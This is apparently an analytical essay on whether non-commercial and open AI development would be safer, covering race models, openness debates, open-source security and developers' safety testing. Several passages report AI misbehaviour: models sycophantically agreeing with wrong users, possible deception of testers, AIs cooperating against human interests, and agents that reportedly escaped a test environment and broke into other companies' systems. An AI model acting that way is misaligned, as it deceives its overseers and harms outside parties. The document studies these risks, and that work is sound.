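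For Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, the researchers could also examine checkpoints saved after each stage of post-training. The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Another common stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the preferred one. Olmo 2 went through DPO before reinforcement learning, while Apertus went through DPO afterwards. If the same change followed DPO in both models, DPO's place in the sequence would be unlikely to explain that change.

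Olmo 3 allowed a further check because Ai2 had trained several versions from the same base model. Two of them, one for long reasoning and one for conversation, began with supervised fine-tuning, while a third went straight to reinforcement learning. If a change also appears in the third version, supervised fine-tuning can't be its only cause. Researchers with only Google's or Alibaba's weights would have to guess the training recipe and pay to repeat the post-training themselves.

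*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The researchers gave a model each multiple-choice question once on its own, then 80 more times with a prompt suggesting either the correct answer or a wrong one. They repeated this on 13 checkpoints to look for the stage where suggestions begin to sway the model. The checkpoints include two post-trained versions of the same Llama 3.1 base model, one by Meta and one by Ai2. Ai2 released the intermediate stages of its version, but for Meta's the researchers had only the base model and the final one.

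### Olmicro as a deliberate research tool

Pythia is now a poor stand-in for modern models. Its largest version does no better than guessing on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ai2 says researchers asked for newer models they could study on modest hardware, so it built the five Olmicro models. All five follow the same recipe and can handle about 64,000 tokens.

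The smallest model took about 190 chip-hours to pretrain, which would cost roughly $400 at $2 per chip-hour, though the newer chips Ai2 used cost more to rent. A university group could afford to train it several times, changing one thing each time, such as removing a type of text from the data. Pretraining the largest model would cost about $43,000 at the same rate. Restarting from a checkpoint would cost less than a full run.

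Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the average test scores of the four smaller models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. This makes Olmicro useful for testing training methods with less compute before trying them on larger models.

A company that sells access to its models has little reason to publish more than a thousand partly trained versions of them. Non-commercial developers probably add the most through projects like Pythia and Olmicro, because these can be valuable even when their models are far behind the frontier.

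### Where small open models fall short

Olmicro's trend line covers only a tenfold range of sizes, and Kimi K3 has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest Olmicro model. An average score can also rise smoothly while a particular behaviour appears suddenly. The safety problems that worry researchers most, such as a model deceiving its testers, may require planning that small models can't do. Researchers can use a small model to develop a method for detecting deception, but they still have to test it on a capable one.

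The larger Olmo 3 is less limited, but Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* concludes that it lags behind the best frontier models and that its value lies in its transparency. Open post-training recipes have probably fallen behind as well. OpenAI improved its models for almost three years mainly through post-training and reasoning, and kept many of the details secret. Ai2, by comparison, extended its reinforcement learning by 21 days, using about $226,000 worth of chip time. A study that finds the source of sycophancy in Olmo 2 may therefore describe a process that leading companies no longer use.

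Closed companies can also use open results without sharing anything in return. Ai2's *Olmo Hybrid* found that a new model design could match the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on MMLU after training on 49% fewer tokens. Because Ai2 published the work, any company can try the design and keep its improvements secret. Google has already recreated the training run for that Olmo 3 model on its own chips and announced the result, but a company could do the same in private. Secretive developers can therefore combine published ideas with their own. Sharing can also intensify a race by narrowing the gap between competitors.

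This one-way flow is much less of a problem for safety research. A better test for sycophancy does the most good if the companies with the most widely used models adopt it, whether or not they give anything back.

### What only company researchers can study

A closed company's safety researchers can examine the weights and checkpoints of its best models, including unreleased ones. They can also see the training data and, where privacy rules allow, how people use the models. If they find a problem, they may be able to change the training before release. An outsider with a subscription can only ask the model questions and report what it does.

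Company researchers can study the most capable models, which is a serious advantage because those models may have problems that smaller ones lack. But the company decides what its researchers may publish, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Open-weight models like Kimi K3 partly solve this, since well-funded outsiders can study the internals of a model near the frontier. They still can't trace its behaviour back through training, because Moonshot has not released the full record.

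If commercial AI disappeared, outside researchers might be able to study the most capable models in full, though those models would be less advanced than the ones today's companies could have made. Access would depend on developers choosing to be open. At MAGIC, the proposed international laboratory, outsiders would still need permission to examine the models.

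## Racing for money, for credit and for power

Developers who give up profit may still want to finish first, and rushing leaves them less time for safety work. Researchers can race for credit, and governments can race for military or political power. Free sharing could make these races closer by helping those behind catch up.

### How a race makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

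In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

It helps to think of a safe AI as producing a benefit B that everyone shares and a prize P that only the winner gets. The winner then receives B + P and the others receive B, so

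e = P / (B + P)

The value of e is 0.8 if the prize is worth four times the shared benefit, and 0.2 if it is worth a quarter of the shared benefit. The prize can be money, fame or power.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. Its limit follows from the second team's choices:

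1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff.
2. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e when the leader's AI is safe and nothing when it isn't. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
3. The second team will stay behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D. This simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

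The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

### Less profit and more sharing

Suppose D is 0.2 and e is 0.8. The leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader tried to raise its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would give it a payoff of about 0.3, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for staying behind, so it would overtake the leader.

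If removing private gain reduced e to 0.2, the second team would get most of the benefit even if it lost. The leader, with a lead of 0.2, could then choose complete safety (0.2/0.2 = 1). But if sharing its methods cut that lead to 0.05, its safety would fall back to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The table also includes companies that seek profit and share everything.

| Developers | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
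|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, secret methods | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Commercial, shared methods | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Non-commercial, secret methods | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| Non-commercial, shared methods | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

These numbers are invented, so the percentages aren't forecasts. They illustrate that openness and the lack of a profit motive can push safety in opposite directions. If sharing cuts the leader's lead to a quarter of its original size, enmity also has to fall to a quarter of its original level for safety to stay the same.

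Sharing might itself reduce enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies and discoveries to build trust, and a team that expects to receive the winner's methods has less to lose if another team wins. The effect of openness therefore depends on whether it reduces the value of winning more than it reduces the leading team's lead.

They also calculated the risk before anyone knows which team will lead. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so a larger µ means skill matters more compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. The next table uses their formulas with µ = 1.

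| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, and more teams increase it. Outside the table's range, though, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the biggest gambles, and they are less likely to win when they have many rivals.

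Teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, because a team takes the most risk when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. Openness tends to give teams this information. It can also bring more teams into the race and make their capabilities more similar, which lowers µ. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and full information, lowering µ from 1 to 0.2 raises the risk from 42% to 87%.

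### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues mention several simplifications in their model. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that teams know a capability either exactly or not at all. It also excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Other omissions matter more for a world without profit. The model takes each team's capability as given, but teams without investors would have less computing power and would probably progress more slowly, which could give safety researchers more time. The model also doesn't let teams invent precautions that slow them down less, although sharing such inventions would help every team. It also leaves out governments that set rules and customers who avoid dangerous products. Companies have some commercial reason to be careful, because they can lose business after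 an accident.

The model also assumes that one winner takes the whole prize. AI companies have so far released similar systems within months of one another, and coming second has been profitable. The model would fit better if the first company to automate AI research gained a lead that nobody else could close.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked on the race model, later wrote a broader analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely and releasing all relevant code as soon as is practical.

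In the short term, he expects openness to spread existing tools more widely and do more good than harm. The medium-term effect on progress is less clear. A law or social norm that forced every developer to be open would speed up progress only if the gains from sharing outweighed any fall in companies' research spending. A single developer that chooses to share its basic research probably speeds up the field.

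Bostrom separates two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good.

Faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already share much of their work, so more openness would help them less than it would help other AI researchers, and safety could fall behind. But advanced AI might also arrive in time to prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. People alive today would benefit sooner too, which matters a lot to someone who gives them priority over future generations. Bostrom considers all these effects fairly weak because he expects openness to change the speed of progress only modestly.

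He is more worried about a closer race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the frontier. Suppose the leader needs another six months to install and test its controls after the rest of the AI is finished. With a large lead it can take the six months, but in a close race it may lose the lead to a less careful developer if it does. The leader would have a similar problem if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

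A closer race has a political advantage, because one small group is less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself, but it makes global coordination harder. If advanced technology makes attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers could be extremely dangerous. Bostrom also points out that openness gives more influence to whoever owns the most computers, which would often be an existing government or large company, unless the last step to advanced AI was a clever idea that a small group could find and implement with few computers.

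Openness could help with the control problem by letting outsiders examine the most advanced systems. Outside criticism is especially useful on safety, because developers get less feedback on safety than on capability and can more easily fool themselves about it. Outsiders may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about improving one developer's product. Bostrom notes that if a group is unusually altruistic, its outside contributors might instead care less about safety than its own members do.

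A developer that commits to sharing can also give rivals less reason to race. If they expect to benefit whoever wins, they can be patient. This is the same effect as lowering e in the race model, and it is the best argument that openness could make a race safer.

Bostrom's advice depends on what developers share. He strongly favours openness about safety methods, and generally favours openness about goals and how an organisation makes decisions. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. For scientific ideas and code, he suggests that a project might share freely at first and stop before the final stages. But a promise to share is worth little to rivals if the project can withdraw it just when the technology becomes powerful. OpenAI's later turn to closed models shows that this can happen.

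### The most careless developer

When OpenAI announced its plans in December 2015, co-chairs Elon Musk and Sam Altman argued that widely available AI would prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Altman expected many AIs, mostly in the hands of good people, to stop the occasional bad actor. He thought it would be far more dangerous if one person or company controlled an AI that nothing else could match.

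In *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog post published that month, Scott Alexander (2015) objected that this plan ignored the danger of AI that nobody could control. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because testing takes time, so Dr. Good hopes that the best researchers will join her and give her a head start. But if she publishes everything she discovers, Dr. Amoral can download it and launch his AI while she is still testing hers, so openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

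Alexander's objection depends on AI going from modest to superhuman abilities very quickly and being hard to control without long preparation. He accepted that OpenAI's plan would make more sense if progress were slow and control were easy. Even then, he thought the danger of monopoly was exaggerated, since governments can break up companies, and Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft without anyone releasing the code of Windows. He also considered rule by a powerful company much less bad than human extinction.

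Bostrom gives more weight to concentrated power, but he doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all built on the same open code, their systems might share a flaw and fail together. The AIs might also cooperate against human interests.

Events since 2015 give both sides some support. Progress has taken years, and several companies have comparable models, which is closer to the gradual development that would make OpenAI's plan sensible. Dr. Amoral would also need a great deal of computing power, which an open-source release wouldn't give him. But leading companies now think they may be close to automating AI research, which could cause the sudden jump Alexander feared. Alexander's objection is strongest for a project at the frontier, because Dr. Amoral gains little from a charity's model if he can already download a better one from a company.

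### Racing for credit in protein research

Academics race to be first even without the prospect of profit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how this affects speed and quality, using the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of three-dimensional protein structures. Each entry has objective scores for how precise the experiment was and how well the structure fits the data, so they did not have to judge quality by a paper's popularity.

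Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific potential by predicting how many citations its structure would attract, using only facts that scientists could have known beforehand. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a drop that would take an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

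Important proteins might be harder to work with, so Hill and Stein adjusted for the proteins' size and complexity. This reduced the quality difference by only 10%. They also compared university and company scientists with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. One of these groups describes itself as "less influenced by personal, institutional or commercial gain". The last two rows of the table compare high-potential proteins with low-potential ones.

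| | University and company scientists | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures in the study | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Share with a journal article | 83% | 19% |
| Share involved in a priority race | 8% | 3% |
| Average time from collecting data to releasing the structure | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Difference in time for high-potential proteins | About 2.5 months shorter | About 2 months longer |
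| Difference in quality for high-potential proteins | About 0.7 standard deviations lower | About 0.3 standard deviations lower |

Structural genomics scientists spent slightly more time on important proteins than on less important ones, while other scientists rushed the important ones. This difference suggests that competition shortens work on important proteins by more than four months and lowers its quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison is imperfect because structural genomics groups tend to choose smaller and less studied proteins. But the two groups did work of similar quality on less important proteins, which scientists had little reason to race to finish.

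Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly told some that a competitor was very likely and others that one was unlikely. Those who expected a competitor planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower overall and 5% to 10% lower on repeating the main experiment or running additional ones. Researchers in most other fields gave similar answers when Hill and Stein extended the survey to more than 8,000 people.

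Later scientists recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. About 35% of the structures from university and company scientists were less precise than a suggested standard for designing drugs.

This is good evidence that removing profit would leave a strong reason to rush. It also suggests that removing fame needn't slow the release of results. Structural genomics groups released their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often didn't take time to write an article. They had salaries, equipment and a clear public goal, so they are a better guide to a well-funded public AI laboratory than to unpaid volunteers.

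The parallel with AI safety is looser. Other researchers can correct a low-quality protein structure, while a dangerous AI might do irreversible harm. But repeating an experiment before publication is similar to running another safety test before release, and researchers could have the same reasons to skip either.

Reducing the reward for being first may be easier than eliminating credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention. Scientists seem to expect to lose a lot of credit when they are beaten, according to *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. Some journals have therefore promised to consider work fairly even if a rival has just published the same result. AI conferences could do the same for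 developers who took longer because they tested more.

### Rivalry between states

Governments can race without any prospect of profit, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. Replacing companies with competing national laboratories could make an AI race more dangerous. A company that loses a market may go bankrupt, but a government may fear that losing the race would leave its country at a rival's mercy. In the race model, that fear would put e close to 1. With the same lead of 0.2, the leading country's safety would be about 0.2, slightly worse than the 0.25 in the commercial example.

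Ideology and prestige can also drive a race, on a smaller scale. OpenAI's founders planned to race Google while OpenAI was still a charity, partly because they didn't trust a rival to control such a powerful technology. A group that thinks only its own values are safe has a reason to win even if winning earns it nothing.

Governments could also remove the competition by working together. Armstrong and colleagues think merging teams is the most helpful way to reduce their number, and a single international laboratory, such as the proposed MAGIC, would merge them. The countries involved would still have to trust one another not to run secret projects.

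### AI companies ask for help to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI progress, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

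Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race between AI labs to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by competing whatever the others do, but all would be better off cooperating. Leo Gao, who co-founded EleutherAI and now works at OpenAI, called for companies to coordinate to "slow down the race". Another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments might accept catastrophic risks for fear of falling behind.

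The signers included chief scientists and company founders, but they were a small share of employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count in which they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development, and that Altman and Musk backed him. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, even if it reduced their growth.

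These statements are strong evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to go faster than they think is safe, but weaker evidence that profit is the main cause. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, which gives investors a large stake in rapid progress. American companies and officials also fear losing the lead to China, where open-weight models are catching up, and that fear would remain if every laboratory were a public body. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in June, according to DigiconAsia, that a useful pause would need laboratories in several countries to follow common rules, and that it could fail if the United States or China feared falling behind.

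Companies can show some restraint even while competing. Altman said in July that OpenAI had paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. But a company may find it easier to stop briefly after an embarrassing accident than to wait for months because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

Companies that agree to slow down together may also break the law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that American competition law may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even where cooperation would clearly help the public. Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

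Critics say the companies are acting out of self-interest. A rule that slows everyone could preserve the leaders' advantage, and expensive safety requirements could keep smaller competitors out. Anthropic's other positions partly support this criticism. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter defending open-weight models that July, and that it asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business as well as its safeguards. Anthropic said, however, that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

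Self-interest can't fully explain the appeals for a slowdown, because academics and other critics of the AI companies made them long before the companies did. Many signers also probably own shares that would lose value if growth slowed. It is harder to judge whether the companies would accept that loss. US Vice President JD Vance said they were "begging the government to regulate them", but according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, nobody seems willing to slow down. Companies would behave this way if they sincerely wanted a joint slowdown but feared going first, or if they only wanted to look responsible.

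## How carefully projects with no income test and protect their models

A developer that can't profit from a model has less to gain by being careless, but it may not have the money to test the model properly. The same is true of free software, where a few unpaid people often maintain programs that much of the internet depends on. Among AI developers, the big closed companies publish by far the most safety testing, although their models also need it most.

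### Why a nonprofit might cut fewer corners

Parents can't easily check how good a nursery's teachers are, and they can't sue if the teaching is slightly worse than they hoped. The owner can therefore make more money by hiring cheaper staff after the parents have paid. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, argue that a founder can reassure customers by giving up the right to take profits.

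In their model, the founder collects a price P and then chooses the quality q, which costs c(q). The founder also bears a personal cost of b for each unit by which quality falls short of an ideal level, q*. This can be a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The owner of a company keeps the surplus as cash, and ends up with

P − c(q) − b(q* − q)

The founder of a nonprofit can spend the surplus only on things like nicer offices and shorter working days. If a dollar's worth of these is worth only d dollars to the founder, where d is less than 1, the founder ends up with

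d × [P − c(q)] − b(q* − q)

A company's owner improves quality until the cost of the next unit, c′(q), reaches b. A nonprofit's founder continues until that cost reaches b/d, because a dollar spent on quality means giving up only d dollars' worth of perks. The nonprofit therefore chooses higher quality, as long as each improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose c(q) = q²/2, so the next unit of quality costs q. If b is 0.4 and d is 0.5, the company stops at a quality of 0.4 and the nonprofit at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The nonprofit spends 0.32 on quality, four times the company's 0.08, even though both founders care equally about quality.

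Glaeser and Shleifer cite research in which for-profit nursing homes gave residents more sedatives, a cheap way to keep them calm. But some studies of hospitals had trouble finding any difference in quality. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that quality too vague to write into a contract is also hard for researchers to measure. If they are right, their theory is hard to test.

Weak incentives also give a nonprofit less reason to keep its costs down, according to a commentary from SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions. Some companies do charitable work without giving up profits. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) gives the example of Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit lenders that have helped expand access to capital in developing countries.

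### Where the theory fits AI badly

The model assumes a surplus to spend. A project with no income has a fixed budget instead, and most of it may go on training. If the nonprofit in the example had only 0.05 left to spend on quality, it could reach a quality of about 0.32 at most, below the company's 0.4.

In a second version of the model, a donation raises a nonprofit's quality because its founder already has plenty of perks and cares less about getting more. A company's owner would keep the money. So a donor who wants safer AI may achieve more by giving to a nonprofit than by funding a company, provided the nonprofit doesn't spend the donation on a bigger AI model.

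AI can also hurt people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. A founder who cares about strangers still has a high b, and would take more care at a charity than at a company. But buyers have little reason to pay extra for other people's safety, which removes the selfish reason to start a charity.

The example shows how strong that reason has to be. Suppose the ideal quality is 1, a perfect product sells for z, and the price falls by m for each unit of missing quality. The founder then gets more satisfaction from a nonprofit only if m is greater than z − 0.16. That means m has to be above 0.84 if a perfect product sells for 1, and above 4.84 if it sells for 5. The founder of a project with a very valuable product would therefore be tempted to choose a company unless buyers care enormously about hidden quality, which fits OpenAI's history. Glaeser and Shleifer also warn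 that nonprofit status is a useful promise only if the founder can't convert the organisation later and keep the profits.

Competition for credit can also make projects with no income rush, because d reduces only the value of money. A charity's researchers still get full credit for finishing first, and university scientists rushed their protein structures to get that credit.

The closest thing to a real test came when OpenAI, then still purely a charity, held back GPT-2. This is how a nonprofit should behave under the theory, but OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost very little by waiting.

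### Security in volunteer-run software

The 2020 survey that found open-source contributors did little security work may have undercounted it. According to *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (2021), the 2.27% figure is the share of time people spent responding to security issues. Respondents may not have counted time spent writing careful code or designing programs to be hard to attack. Many of them were also paid for open-source work, so the survey doesn't show that wages solve the problem of too little security work.

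OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts internet traffic, is the best-known case of neglect. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in released versions for two years and let anyone read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Before the discovery, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, even though a large share of the world's secure websites relied on it. Technology companies then pledged nearly $4 million to support OpenSSL and similar projects. These companies had also missed the flaw while using the program, so the profit motive had not made them check the free software they used.

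An attacker took advantage of an overworked volunteer more directly in the case of xz, a free program for compressing files. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Somebody calling themselves Jia Tan did useful work on xz for about two years, while other accounts pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained permission to publish new versions, and in early 2024 hid a backdoor in two of them that could have let the attacker into many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. He could trace the cause because he could inspect the program, although the attacker had put a crucial piece in the release packages but not in the public code.

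AI has since added to the workload. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that volunteers maintain the vast majority of open-source software and that AI agents were flooding them with reports of flaws. The best-documented example is curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and six other volunteers received 181 reports in 2025, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026).

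At first, many of the reports were nonsense. The share describing real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%, according to the blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. Curl stopped paying for valid reports on 1 February 2026. After that, the reports became more numerous and much better, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

These reports were harder to deal with because the team couldn't dismiss them. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. *26th May 2026*, a post on Simon Willison's blog, quotes Stenberg saying that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess and says that reports rarely include a fix. One report a day, each taking a working day to assess,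 would occupy about 1.4 people full-time. By comparison, two recent "gold" sponsors each give the project $1,000 a month, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). He described the result as "fine" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). He had feared a flood of reports in August, but the team received only seven in the first week, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability (Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). The pause was still a gamble, because anyone who found a serious flaw on 2 July would have had to wait a month for the team to look at it.

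Curl, an unusually careful project with constant automated testing, code reviews and outside audits, shows that volunteers can produce excellent software. They struggle when security work jumps and they have no money to hire anyone. Other large projects have the same trouble. The Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week in 2024 and between five and ten a day by March 2026. Maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

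Companies have started to pay for some of this work. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. After an emergency in October over flaws in PHP, the language behind nearly 70% of websites, Quintin (2026) argued for funding such projects properly in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*.

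### What AI developers do before and after release

Many AI developers test whether a model refuses harmful requests or repeats stereotypes. Dangerous-capability tests instead measure what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. For example, they check whether it could help a beginner make a biological weapon, break into a company's network or sabotage its developer's research.

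These tests can be elaborate. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the testing of nine companies' models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine experts in biology and two in chemistry look for ways the model could help with known weapons. It also tested versions without the training that makes the model refuse. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished questions about laboratory work with viruses, and had it attack 15 simulated networks.

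The institute's researchers found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4. Z.ai told them it had released the same version of GLM-5 that it tested for safety, but gave no details of the tests. GLM-5's technical report includes a score for finding vulnerabilities in real software, but presents it as a measure of the model's skill rather than its danger.

| Developer and model | Dangerous-capability tests before release | Outside testing before release | Published safety policy | Monitoring after release |
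|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience, BLOOM | None known | None known | Ethical charter; licence forbids some uses | None known |
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX-20B | None known | None known | Essay on why it releases models | None known |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | None known | None known | None known with danger thresholds | None known for downloaded copies |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | None known | None known | Charter of values for the model; no known danger thresholds | None known for downloaded copies |
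| DeepSeek, V4 | None reported | None known | No safety framework | No details known |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details given | None known | No safety framework | Some arrangements for handling incidents |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology, chemistry, hacking, AI research and deception | Yes, including the UK AI Security Institute | Detailed framework | Yes, on its own service |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biology, chemistry, hacking, AI research and deception | Yes, including US and UK government institutes | Detailed framework | Yes, with regular reports on misuse |

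A developer marked "None known" may still have done something, since small teams often don't write up everything they try. The table also leaves out more ordinary safety work. Ai2, for instance, trains its assistants to refuse harmful requests and has published tools for testing whether they do. A developer can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's machine, so the last column partly reflects the decision to release weights.

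### Allowing for differences in capability

BLOOM was roughly as capable as GPT-3, so a test of whether it could design a virus would probably have found very little, and it would be unfair to criticise BigScience for not running one. Olmo 3 and Apertus are more capable, but testing them is less useful when people who want to misuse a model can already download a stronger one from a company.

This excuse may not last much longer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. If non-commercial developers are one to two years behind, their models would reach the same level in 2026 or 2027. These models might still be less dangerous, because they are smaller and may know less specialised biology,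 but someone would have to test them to find out.

Lack of money explains only part of the missing testing. Hiring eleven experts, the number Anthropic used, for a month at the salary Ai2 offers a postdoctoral researcher would cost about $146,000, or 5% of the $2.75 million worth of computing that went into Olmo 3. Realistic hacking tests would add to the cost, and Ai2 would need people who know how to design them. Still, a charity that can train a 32-billion-parameter model could probably afford some basic tests, especially if a government institute helped.

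DeepSeek and Z.ai have a weaker excuse because strong Chinese open-weight models trail the closed frontier by months, and safeguards make a closed model harder to misuse than an equally capable downloaded one. The Future of Life Institute warns against simple comparisons of Chinese and American companies, because Chinese companies answer more to regulators and publish fewer voluntary promises. But it also found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks.

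### What the safety ratings show

Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table also includes scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December 2025. "Current harms" covers how models behave now and what damage they have done, and "existential safety" covers plans for controlling much more powerful AI.

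| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

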